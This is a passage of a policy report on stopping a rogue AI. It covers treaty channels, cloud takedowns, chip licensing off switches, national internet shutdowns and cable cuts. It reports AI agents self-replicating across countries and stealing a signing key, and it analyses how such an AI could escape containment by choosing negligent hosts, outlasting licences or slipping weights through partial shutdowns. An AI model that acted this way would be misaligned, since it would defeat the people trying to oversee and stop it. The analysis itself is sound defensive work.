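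The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, also has a faster channel. Each party must keep a contact point available around the clock. An American investigator could ask the Finnish contact point for technical advice, or ask it to have a provider preserve stored data before someone deletes it. This can work within hours or days. But preserving data only means keeping a copy, so the server can go on running. The treaty doesn't generally require contact points to switch off machines for one another. The United States would normally still need to make a formal request to have the server seized, although the contact point could help speed it up.

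A protocol to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in 2022, provides for faster assistance between states in emergencies, which it defines as significant and imminent risks to a person's life or safety. An AI interfering with a hospital would probably qualify, but one quietly copying itself might not, even though that is the best time to stop it. The protocol binds only the states that ratify it, and China and Russia haven't joined even the original convention.

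The quickest way to disconnect a server is often to ask the company that runs it. Most cloud providers reserve the right to suspend customers who use their machines for attacks, and a provider that decides to act can disconnect a rented server in minutes. A company with data centres in many countries can generally do this from its headquarters. If the Finnish server belonged to an American cloud company, US officials could call the company, which could switch off the machine without waiting for a Finnish court.

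The company also needs time to decide. It has to check that the request is genuine, find the right customer and consider what else would stop working. With good contacts and clear evidence, that might take less than an hour. But a small provider might not read its abuse reports until after the weekend, and some hosting companies attract criminal customers by ignoring such reports. An AI looking for somewhere to keep running would have reason to prefer those companies.

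Police forces can take down servers in several countries at once. In Operation Endgame in May 2024, they took down or disrupted more than 100 servers used to spread malicious software, mostly within three days. But they had identified the servers and coordinated the legal steps beforehand. Against a newly discovered AI, they would have to do this work while it was spreading.

In the replication experiment by Air and colleagues, a model spread from Canada to three other countries in under three hours. Canadian police using formal channels would have needed help from the United States, Finland and India, and as of 2025 India had not joined the Budapest Convention. If one global cloud company had owned all the machines, it could have switched them off from a single office. Four unrelated owners would each have had to be persuaded separately, and a single refusal would have left a copy running.

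## Off switches built into AI chips

Cutting a data centre's power or network links requires someone who can reach the machines or their cables. An off switch inside the chip would not, because the chip would stop when a remote authority withheld permission to run, even if responders had never found the building. Researchers have published several designs, but as of December 2026 no maker is publicly known to sell an AI chip with one. Most of the designers wanted to prevent chip smuggling or the training of dangerous models, which is easier than stopping a copy that is already running.

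### Stopping a chip from a distance

The simplest switch is a remote command. An authority sends the chip a signed message, and the chip checks the signature and halts. This takes seconds if the message arrives, but an uncooperative owner or an AI that controls the server can block it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places.

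His design therefore reverses the default, so that the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. The permission is a *licence*, a short message that the issuer signs with a secret private key. The chip contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. A renewal has four steps:

1. A circuit on the chip generates a new random number, which the chip's owner passes to the issuer.
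2. If the issuer agrees to the renewal, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to a usage allowance.
4. Each operation that the circuit permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip doesn't have to be online, since someone can carry the number and the licence back and forth on a storage device.

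The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a server that restarted after a power cut couldn't use its AI chips until the issuer gave approval.

### How long a licence should last

If chip licences last 30 days and the issuer stops all renewals on 1 March, a chip licensed just before the cutoff can run until 31 March. Other chips stop sooner, but a rogue copy could move from those to chips with time left, so it would have up to 30 days, which is ample time to look for machines without the switch.

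With one-hour licences, every copy of the AI on a licensed chip would stop within an hour of the issuer ending renewals. But if a software fault put the issuer offline for an afternoon, the chips in every hospital, bank and laboratory that relied on these licences would stop too. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore communication by another route.

Short licences also require far more signatures. For a rough estimate, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with a thousand separately licensed circuits. If every circuit needed a new licence each hour, the issuer would sign 24 billion licences a day, or about 280,000 a second. With 30-day licences, it would sign about 33 million a day.

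Petrie's design is also limited because its counter measures work rather than time. An allowance meant to last 30 days at full load would last 300 days on a chip running at a tenth of that load. An AI could therefore outlast a shutdown by running more slowly. To enforce a limit in days, the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't tamper with.

Even with the right licence period, the issuer has to decide which chips to refuse. A basic licence request contains a random number and no information about what the chip is running, so a hijacked server in an ordinary data centre would keep getting renewals while running a copy of the AI. The issuer can refuse particular chips only if someone has already traced the AI to them, and by then it may have moved. Refusing all renewals doesn't require tracing, but it would stop all AI work on licensed chips, including defensive work like Hugging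 Face's analysis of the July attack.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder option in which a chip without a licence keeps working at reduced capacity. This would be less disruptive for some users, but it might only slow a rogue copy.

### Three designs

*Offline licensing* in firmware, the basic software stored on a device, is the design closest to use. Petrie proposed a version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024). It requires a chip that accepts only firmware signed by its maker, blocks a return to older versions, and has secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, already has these features, and Petrie estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year. But someone would have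 to install the new firmware on chips already sold, and an unwilling owner could keep the old version. A well-equipped attacker might also defeat the check by physically tampering with a chip, though doing this reliably on thousands of chips could be difficult.

*Embedded off switches* are meant to be harder to disable than a firmware check, which may have a single weak point. Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling something simple but essential, such as addition or the routing of data. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic next to them. One circuit takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or only 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The design is still vulnerable to mistakes in the circuits, flaws in the cryptography and sabotage during manufacturing. A faulty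 circuit could also stop a legitimate user's chip.

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, could enforce rules about what an AI chip does as well as switch it on and off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure containing the chip and a second processor, which can enforce these rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and, optionally, destroys the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the hardware into new chips, retrofitting it to existing ones or relying on firmware alone.

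Rules about what a chip may run would work much better against a rogue AI than a plain off switch. Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only particular model weights or approved programs. The licence issuer could then block one model and leave the rest running, without having to find any copies of it. The issuer would still have to recognise the model after someone, or the AI itself, had changed the weights slightly. A list of approved models would avoid this problem, but then every company and university would need permission for each new model.

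### What exists in late 2026

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest readiness grade to both hardware that monitors or restricts a chip's use and models locked to specific hardware so that stolen weights won't run elsewhere. Nine months later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still called enforcement built into hardware largely theoretical.

The working technology locates chips but doesn't stop them. Researchers have demonstrated one method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns cryptographic proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres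 away.

Nvidia also sells software called Fleet Intelligence, which reports where chips are and how they are working. The software reads data but can't switch a chip off or change what the chip does (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). It was optional at first, so a smuggler could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has given no date for enforcing the rule, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

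This could help investigators find the building faster after they have traced an AI to a provider, but someone would still have to switch the machine off.

### Chips without a switch

If makers added a switch to every new AI chip from tomorrow, the chips already in use would still lack one. If the world's AI chips had a total performance of 100 units today, and that total multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would reach 250 units after one year, 625 after two and about 1,560 after three. If nobody retired an old chip, 100 of those 1,560 units would come from chips without a switch.

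The table shows the share of total performance that comes from chips without a switch. The last column shows this share if makers responsible for a tenth of all new performance leave the switch out.

| Years after the switch arrives | Every maker takes part | Makers of a tenth don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 16% |

The growth rate is realistic. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the old chips' share would be 44% after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three.

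These percentages overstate how well the switch would defend against a rogue AI. The old chips' share falls because new chips are added, but the old chips can still run as many copies of the AI as before. A limit on large-scale training might still work if the remaining 6.4% had no switch, but a rogue AI can survive on one suitable server. Old chips are also slower than new ones, so they make up a larger share of chips than of performance. If new chips were on average twice as fast, chips without a switch would still be about 12% of all chips after three years.

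If some makers don't take part, the share of performance from chips without a switch never falls below those makers' share of new production. In the table's example, that share approaches 10%, but the total performance of these chips grows every year. After three years, it would be about 246 units, nearly two and a half times the world's total at the start.

Delay would also leave chips without a switch in use. Petrie warns that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture. If the first chips with a switch shipped two years from now, 625 units of chips without one would already be in use. That number would fall as owners retired chips, but they might sell the retired chips to someone else, possibly in another country.

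The calculation also leaves out ordinary computers. The designs are for specialised AI chips in data centres. A switch in those chips could keep the largest models off most suitable machines, but it wouldn't stop smaller models from spreading across home computers.

### Nvidia's objection and China's suspicion

Supporters value the switch because it would still work after other controls had failed. A government could stop stolen or smuggled chips without knowing where they were. Petrie argues that this would be especially useful if the risks changed suddenly, for example if a laboratory found that a common way of building AI produced systems that sought power. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe licensing as a pause button that governments could press after the chips were in use. Petrie (2024) also makes a commercial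 argument, suggesting that makers might be allowed to sell licensed chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected built-in off switches in August 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because whoever gained control of one could disable the chips, which are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as data centres. The company compares the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users distrusted it. Nvidia accepts software that customers can turn off, such as remote wipe on a phone.

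A switch that customers control wouldn't help if the customer was the problem, or if a rogue AI had taken over the customer's systems. The Clipper comparison also fits a secret back door better than a published design that outsiders can inspect. But Nvidia has a good point about central control, because Petrie's design has thousands of circuits on the chip and relatively few keys outside it. A thief could use the keys to license every chip, which would make the switch useless, and destroying the keys could disable the chips permanently.

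A capable AI would have reason to try to steal the keys, and OpenAI's agents already stole and used a signing key in July 2026. Petrie's safeguards include storing keys in tamper-resistant devices, keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign. These make a catastrophic theft much less likely, but they can't remove the risk that an issuer refuses licences by mistake or for political reasons.

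The political risk had come up a week before Nvidia's statement, when Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia had made the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. China's internet regulator also claimed that American experts had revealed a way to shut the chips down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such function.

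The suspicion alone caused a dispute. An openly acknowledged American off switch would give China, and perhaps other countries, a stronger reason to buy chips from makers that left it out. This would increase the number of chips that the switch doesn't cover.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on chip security would help locate chips but would not require an off switch. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The original text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export. Within a year, officials would also assess stronger measures, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and could later require suitable ones.

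The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a lighter version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version didn't require chipmakers to include remote shutdown. *Action Alert* (2026), by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says this version barred the required mechanisms from affecting how the chips function.

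By November, the Senate had added the Act to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package. The current version would make the commerce department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not released or passed the final text. The bill will probably pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

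The Act covers only exports, so a chip that stays in the United States wouldn't need the mechanism. For emergency planning, this matters less than the lack of an off switch, because American authorities have more ways to find and inspect machines at home than abroad.

### Who would hold the keys

Chip designs don't settle who should issue licences. Petrie treats that question as outside the scope of his paper but mentions domestic regulators and members of an international agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a central authority. The chip's maker could also hold the keys, but its home government could then order it not to renew foreign customers' licences.

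Sharing the keys would limit what one holder could do. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each hold one key. If a licence needs all three signatures, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, a shutdown needs all three to refuse. If two are enough, any two can stop the chips by refusing, but one stolen key is useless by itself.

The rule that allows the fastest response to a rogue AI also lets each power switch off its rivals' chips. States worried about coercion would therefore want a shutdown to require wider agreement, which would take longer to reach in an emergency.

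They would also have to choose early, because Petrie wants makers to wire the public keys permanently into the circuit so that nobody can replace them later. A state whose key was left out couldn't add it after the chips were sold. The existing holder could share its private key, but the newcomer would have to trust that the holder hadn't kept a full copy.

Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and data centres around the world run them. A foreign buyer would want evidence that the off switch responded only to the agreed keys. Petrie proposes that auditors examine the design and take apart a sample of finished chips. Nvidia would have to show commercially valuable designs to inspectors its foreign customers trusted, and TSMC would have to let those inspectors check its production.

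Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that makers would probably have to harden chips during manufacturing, and that mechanisms able to withstand an adversary may be difficult to design. The adversary could be a state with physical possession of the chips and its own semiconductor industry.

The United States can attach conditions to Nvidia's exports, but it can't make a Chinese company put an American-controlled switch into chips made in China for use there. FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former American official, as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If so, Chinese chips would account for a smaller share of total computing power than of the total number of chips. But a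 copy of a rogue AI could still run on a slower chip with enough memory, though more slowly.

China could build a similar switch into its own chips and keep the keys. A worldwide stop would then require American and Chinese issuers to refuse renewals at the same time, and the AI could keep running until the last licence expired. If American licences lasted a day and Chinese ones 30 days, an AI with copies on both kinds of chip could run for up to 30 days after the refusal.

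## How states have cut their countries off the internet

Building an off switch into AI chips would take years and require the agreement of rival powers. A government can already take the cruder step of cutting its own country off the internet without that agreement. Egypt did this in 2011, and Iran has done it repeatedly since 2019. Both governments were trying to control people rather than contain software that copies itself, although Iran also cited cyberattacks. These cases therefore show how quickly and completely a state can cut its links, but not how an AI would respond.

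### Egypt withdraws its routes

On 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered a complete internet shutdown. The mobile operator Vodafone confirmed it had received instructions to close services in parts of the country, according to CircleID (2011).

Egyptian networks withdrew their BGP announcements, which left networks abroad without a route to them. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, reconstructed the events from public routing records. At 20:00 GMT, networks abroad had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. About 2,500 of these blocks disappeared within 20 minutes, starting at 22:12. By 23:30 only 176 remained, a fall of 94%. Labovitz (2011) told a mailing list for network operators that traffic had dropped to "a handful of megabits".

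One provider kept all 83 of its address blocks online until 31 January, possibly because its customers included the stock exchange and two large banks. A route for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, stayed up throughout, which Dainotti and colleagues think was probably an oversight. Software that tried every possible connection could have found that route, though a person in Cairo would hardly have noticed it.

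The shutdown lasted about five and a half days. On 2 February, most routes came back within half an hour. The shutdown didn't end the protests and may have brought more people onto the streets.

### Iran filters traffic at the border

The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries nearly all of Iran's international internet traffic. A research institute runs a second, much smaller gateway, mainly for universities. Iran has also built a National Information Network so that domestic services can work without international connections.

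In November 2019, some Iranian operators withdrew routes, as Egyptian operators had, and others blocked traffic. They acted at very different times, according to *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) by IODA, a Georgia Tech project that detects internet outages. In 2022, the Iranian government cut only mobile networks, and only at night, to limit the economic damage.

By June 2025, Iran could block traffic nationwide while leaving its routes in place. Equipment at the border discarded most of the data that arrived. Madory (2026), who directs internet analysis at the network monitoring company Kentik, explains in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* that such a filter can let chosen users through, a practice called *whitelisting*. Withdrawing a route, by contrast, makes every machine that depends on it unreachable.

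Researchers have measured these shutdowns in several ways. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) combined routing records with scans that count the machines answering from inside Iran. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) compared data from several monitoring groups. Cloudflare (2026) measured the traffic that reached its worldwide network.

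| Shutdown | Main method | Measured effect | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Withdrawn routes and blocked traffic | Share of Iran's address blocks visible abroad fell from 85% to 55% (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka) | About 5 days (IODA) |
| September 2022 | Nightly cuts to mobile networks | Fixed lines stayed connected (IODA) | About 100 hours over two weeks (IODA) |
| June 2025 | Filtering at the gateway | International traffic fell about 90% (Aceto and colleagues) | 4 days (IODA) to 2 weeks (Aceto and colleagues) |
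| January 2026 | Filtering at the gateway | Visible machines fell 98% (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka) | 10 days (Aceto and colleagues) to 17 days (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka) |
| February to May 2026 | Filtering, with more exceptions | Traffic fell to well under 1% (Cloudflare) | 87 days (Cloudflare) |

The lengths differ partly because service came back in stages, and monitors disagree about which stage ended the shutdown.

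On 8 January 2026, Iran's internet traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45. The government also cut off the domestic network, landlines, and SIM cards that were supposed to keep their access. Project Ainita, a group that follows the country's internet, suggested that the authorities had acted in a rush, according to IODA.

Iran cut itself off again on 28 February, when American and Israeli air strikes began, but this time the authorities had prepared more exceptions. Ynetnews' *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout* reports that local banking and messaging services kept working. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) describes how officials and allies of the government had SIM cards with unfiltered access, and how state-backed operators later sold similar access to a limited group.

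Some Iranian services also stayed reachable because their traffic never crossed TIC's gateway, where the government could have filtered it. About 98% of the observed routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, led to sites abroad. Five of the video company SabaIdea's 15 address blocks used a foreign delivery network.

On 26 May, hundreds of address blocks in Iran became reachable within 18 hours, which suggests one central decision. Traffic that day peaked at only 40% of its highest level of the year. Habibinia (2026) reports in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* that a month later, connections were still slow and many popular sites were very hard to reach.

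### What the shutdowns cost

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, estimated that the 2011 shutdown cost Egypt at least $90 million. This was the revenue lost from telephone and internet services, about $18 million a day for five days. The true cost was higher because the estimate left out losses to businesses that relied on those services, such as call centres and tourism companies.

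The figures for Iran are less reliable. Ynetnews reports estimates of $30 million to $40 million a day for the second shutdown of 2026, which would come to between $2.6 billion and $3.5 billion over 87 days. *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* (Dovhaniuk, 2026) puts losses at more than $6 million a day, or roughly $520 million in total. Neither article explains how its figure was calculated or which losses it covers. One figure may cover the whole economy and the other only part of it.

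Iran's economy was already under heavy sanctions, and its domestic network kept some business going. A richer country that relied more on foreign cloud services would probably lose much more per day. None of these estimates includes the harm done when a hospital can't reach its records, which could matter more than lost sales in a decision about a rogue AI.

### Few gateways or thousands of operators

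A country is easiest to cut off when its foreign traffic passes through a few places that the government controls. In 2011, Libya had two submarine cables, both landing in Tripoli, and one state-owned network dominated its internet. When the government first cut access that February, 12 of the country's 13 address blocks disappeared within minutes. In Egypt, most or all of the submarine cable connections ran to a single exchange, which was also the state telecommunications company's main site. In Iran, engineers at TIC can block traffic for the whole country without asking each internet provider to act.

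A country with many private operators has no single place where the government can cut every foreign link. If 500 companies have their own links and the government orders them all to disconnect, 99% compliance on the first day still leaves five links open, and other networks in the country may be able to send traffic through them. Officials would also need an accurate list of the 500, including companies that lease private lines to their own offices abroad.

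Russia is trying to gain the kind of control Iran has, but over a network that developed without it. The country has more than 5,000 networks, according to the Internet Society's *Russia's 'Sovereign Internet' Law* (2023). The sovereign internet law came into force on 1 November 2019 and lets regulators cut international connections. It also provides for a national version of DNS, so that Russian software could still look up domain names if the country were disconnected. Operators have to install state-controlled equipment that can inspect and block traffic, and take part in government tests, according to The Moscow Times (2020) and Xataka On's *Russia Has a New, Digital Iron Curtain*. With this equipment in every operator's network, the regulator no longer depends on thousands of companies to carry out its orders.

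Public evidence does not fully support Russia's claims about these tests. According to TechCentral, the newspaper RBC reported in 2021, citing official documents, that Russia had disconnected successfully during a month of tests with all its major operators. After another test in July 2023, an expert interviewed in Scientific American's *Russia Is Trying to Leave the Internet and Build Its Own* questioned what "successful" meant.

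Outsiders could see more in December 2024, when Russia's regulator cut Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia off from the global internet. Dagestan was offline for about 24 hours, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks (TechRadar, *Russia disconnects several regions from the global internet*, 2024). A local internet provider said it knew about customers' complaints but could do nothing (The Record, *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test ‘sovereign internet’*). This suggests that the regulator can act without the operators.

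But the test also disrupted Yandex, Russia's main search engine, even though the aim was to keep important services running. The regulator said it was looking for systems that relied on foreign networks, and Yandex was evidently one of them. A day's outage in three regions is good evidence that Russia can disconnect part of its territory, but weak evidence that the whole country could work normally by itself for weeks.

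### What a cut-off would do to a rogue AI

During Egypt's shutdown, some computers in the country belonged to a *botnet*, a group of hijacked machines that run commands from a controller. They apparently lost contact with the controller and joined the botnet's worldwide scan once the country reconnected. Other computers had the Conficker worm, which can scan for new computers to infect without receiving commands. They kept scanning throughout the shutdown, and some of their traffic still left the country because withdrawing a route blocks incoming replies but not necessarily outgoing data.

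Like the botnet, a rogue agent whose model runs abroad would lose contact with the system controlling it. An AI with its weights inside the country could keep working, as the worm did. Data centres keep their power during an internet shutdown, and if the domestic network stays up, the AI can use it to reach other machines in the country.

A cut-off would do more to keep an AI's weights from crossing the border, but the percentages in the table make it look more complete than it would be. If a country normally exchanged one terabit per second with the rest of the world, a 99.9% cut would still leave one gigabit per second, enough to send a 500 GB model abroad in about an hour. The AI would first have to take over a machine that was still allowed to connect, and every exception for a bank or an official adds another possible target.

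Egypt's cut was much tighter. At five megabits per second, transferring the same model would take more than nine days, longer than the shutdown lasted. But a nine-billion-parameter model compressed to 4.5 GB would take two hours. Even a very strict cut-off might therefore hold back the largest models but let small ones through.

Payments need little internet capacity. During Iran's second shutdown of 2026, Bitcoin activity in the country rose from about 20% to more than 75% of its usual level, while internet traffic stayed below 1%, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). The data can't show who made the payments or how they got through. Still, an AI might be able to pay for a server abroad over a connection too poor for ordinary use.

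A shutdown may also be too slow. Iran needed more than two hours to stop its traffic in January, even with central control. The agents that Air and colleagues tested could replicate in less time than that, so an AI that noticed the first links failing might be able to make another copy abroad.

An internet shutdown during protests largely achieves the government's aim if it stops most people from organising or publishing videos, even if a few still connect by satellite. But a single open link could be enough to defeat a government's attempt to contain an AI.

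People also give up on bad connections sooner than software does. Aceto and colleagues found that in the days before the January shutdown, when Iranian connections were already unreliable, traffic from people fell sharply while automated programs made up a growing share of the total. A partial cut-off could therefore slow the people tracing an AI more than it slowed the AI.

A full shutdown would cut responders off from foreign colleagues and security updates. In January, Iran also took down its domestic network and telephones. If a government did the same to stop an AI from spreading inside the country, responders might have to drive to a data centre to ask its staff to switch off a server. Whitelisting could keep responders connected, but Iran's experience suggests that a state needs to set up the exceptions beforehand, because the January shutdown cut off even the people the government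 had meant to protect.

### Protecting one country or stopping the AI everywhere

Suppose an AI has copies in India and Finland but none in Brazil. If Brazil cuts itself off from the internet, it keeps most of the danger out for a while, but the copies in India and Finland keep running and can spread to every country that is still connected. Brazil also has to reconnect eventually. If the other countries haven't removed the AI by then, Brazil will have gone through the disruption of a shutdown and will still face the same threat, possibly from many more copies.

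A cut-off is most useful to the rest of the world when all the copies of the AI are still in one country. If they were all in Finland, a Finnish cut-off could protect everybody else. But Finland would suffer nearly all the harm from it, and would have to act within hours, before anyone could be sure that the AI was dangerous or that no copy had already left.

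## Submarine cables, internet exchanges and satellites

If a rogue AI already had copies in many countries, cutting off one country would not be enough. Governments might then try to *partition* the internet, dividing it into parts that can't reach one another but may still work internally. Copies in one part could then no longer send the model's weights to machines in another. But this would require switching off or cutting every usable link between the parts, including seabed cables, fibre across land borders, companies' private connections and satellite links.

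In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest internet exchanges and key groups of submarine cables would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. But he judges that physically disconnecting the whole internet in time to counter a rogue AI would be "physically impossible", because too many other links would remain.

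### Counting the links

Submarine cables carry more than 99% of the data that travels between continents. By September 2026, 607 cable systems were in service and companies planned another 102, according to *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (2026) by Burdette of TeleGeography, a company that tracks telecommunications networks. TeleGeography's *2026 Submarine Cable Map* shows 1,893 landing stations, where cables come ashore. The company's cable count leaves out those that serve only governments or research networks, so officials working from its public map would miss some links.

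Vermeer cites one count of more than 1,500 active internet exchanges and another of more than 1,000 with at least two connected networks. A few exchanges, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of traffic. His estimate for the top 10 to 20 exchanges is based on this concentration. It is an expert's judgement, not the result of a simulation. Disrupting most traffic would still leave many routes open.

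Large companies also have links that bypass the exchanges. In November 2025, TeleGeography told the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) that a handful of content providers use 74% of the world's international capacity. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are major investors in new cables, and such companies often connect their networks directly to one another. Closing the public exchanges would leave these private links open.

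The links are more concentrated than the counts suggest, which would help anyone trying to cut them. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, examined 68 cable systems on twelve routes between continents. The share of cable pairs on each route with landing points in the same coastal zone, 25 kilometres in radius, ranged from 31% to 100% (on two routes). They also found that 18 of the 47 network operators they studied had equipment at one campus in Marseille.

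A government could therefore close many supposedly separate connections by acting in a few places, but it might not know which ones an AI was using. Ponraj explains in *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down* that ordinary measuring tools can estimate the delay between two points but often can't identify which submarine cable carried the data. Investigators who had traced traffic from India to Germany might still not know which cable to switch off.

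### The claim about northern Virginia

Vermeer repeats an estimate that 50% to 70% of all internet traffic passed through the data centres of Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, in 2016. Other data make this very unlikely. If it were true, the United States could cripple the internet by closing the data centres in one county.

*Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?* (Stronge, 2019) found that only 23% of the world's international internet capacity connected to the United States. The Washington area, which includes northern Virginia, had about 9% of that American capacity, which works out to about 2% of the world's total. Stronge later told the news site Cardinal News that the American share of international bandwidth in use had fallen from 30% in 2019 to 25% in 2024. Miami, New York and Los Angeles all had more international circuits than Washington.

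These figures aren't conclusive, because much traffic never crosses a border. But northern Virginia also has only about 13% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to a report by the state legislature's research staff. It is the world's largest cluster, and closing it would do great damage, but most of the internet's machines are elsewhere.

### What accidental and suspected deliberate cuts did

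Submarine cables suffer about 200 faults a year, mostly from fishing gear and anchors. The larger incidents give some idea of how difficult it would be to partition the internet deliberately.

On 5 September 2025, four cables failed in the Red Sea, probably because a ship dragged its anchor across them. About 15 cables pass through the narrow strait at the sea's southern end, according to Tom's Hardware's *Commercial ships blamed for Red Sea cable cuts*. Kentik's *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (2025) reports that two providers in the United Arab Emirates, Etisalat and du, each lost two of the networks that connected them to the rest of the world. Within minutes, Etisalat was sending more traffic through its remaining suppliers. One network run by the Yemeni provider YemenNet switched to satellite. According to Firstpost's *Red Sea undersea cable outages slow internet in West, South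 Asia* (2025), Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic and warned customers of longer delays but not of an interruption.

Traffic kept flowing between Europe and Asia because other large cables on the same route were undamaged. Repair was much slower than rerouting. *Middle East internet slowdowns could last months after Red Sea cable damage* (Alomar, 2025) reported that repairs could take weeks or months. *Red sea cable chaos* (Gulf News, 2025) reported that after earlier Red Sea breaks, one cable took about three weeks to repair and another took about four months.

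The Baltic cuts had even less effect. On 17 and 18 November 2024, two cables failed, one between Sweden and Lithuania and the other between Finland and Germany. Aben's *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?* studied the cuts using RIPE Atlas, a network of measuring devices. Delays rose slightly on 20% to 30% of the paths between these devices, without significant data loss, according to a summary in *EnergyNet Explained* (2025). Analysts quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *A Deep Dive Into the Baltic Sea Cable Cuts* (2024) attribute the region's resilience to its many competing network suppliers and widely spread exchanges.

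Both cables were back in service after 10 days. Two later Baltic outages lasted 12 and 33 days, according to the dates in *How the Internet routed around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea* (Aben and Vaquero Ortiz, 2025). A law review article describes the Baltic cables as apparently under attack (Opderbeck, 2026). At least one break was probably an accident, since TeleGeography attributes the January 2025 damage to a ship whose anchor came loose after its last working safety device failed in bad weather. Traffic reroutes in the same way whether the damage is deliberate or accidental.

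West Africa had fewer alternatives when seabed movements off Côte d'Ivoire damaged seven or eight cables on 14 March 2024, affecting 13 countries. Operators moved what traffic they could to undamaged cables, land routes and satellites, and repairs took several weeks. Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022. The country depended on satellite links for about five weeks, and its cash machines stopped working.

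A cut can isolate a country almost completely, as it did Tonga, but only if the country has very few links. Such countries also tend to have few AI chips. The places where a large model could most easily find suitable machines, such as the United States, Germany and Singapore, have many cables, exchanges or land connections.

### A test with Bitcoin

Bitcoin offers a rough comparison for a program spread over many countries. Its network consists of thousands of computers, called *nodes*, that exchange payment records without a central server. Wu and Neumueller (2026) modelled how submarine cable failures would affect these nodes in *Bitcoin Under Stress*.

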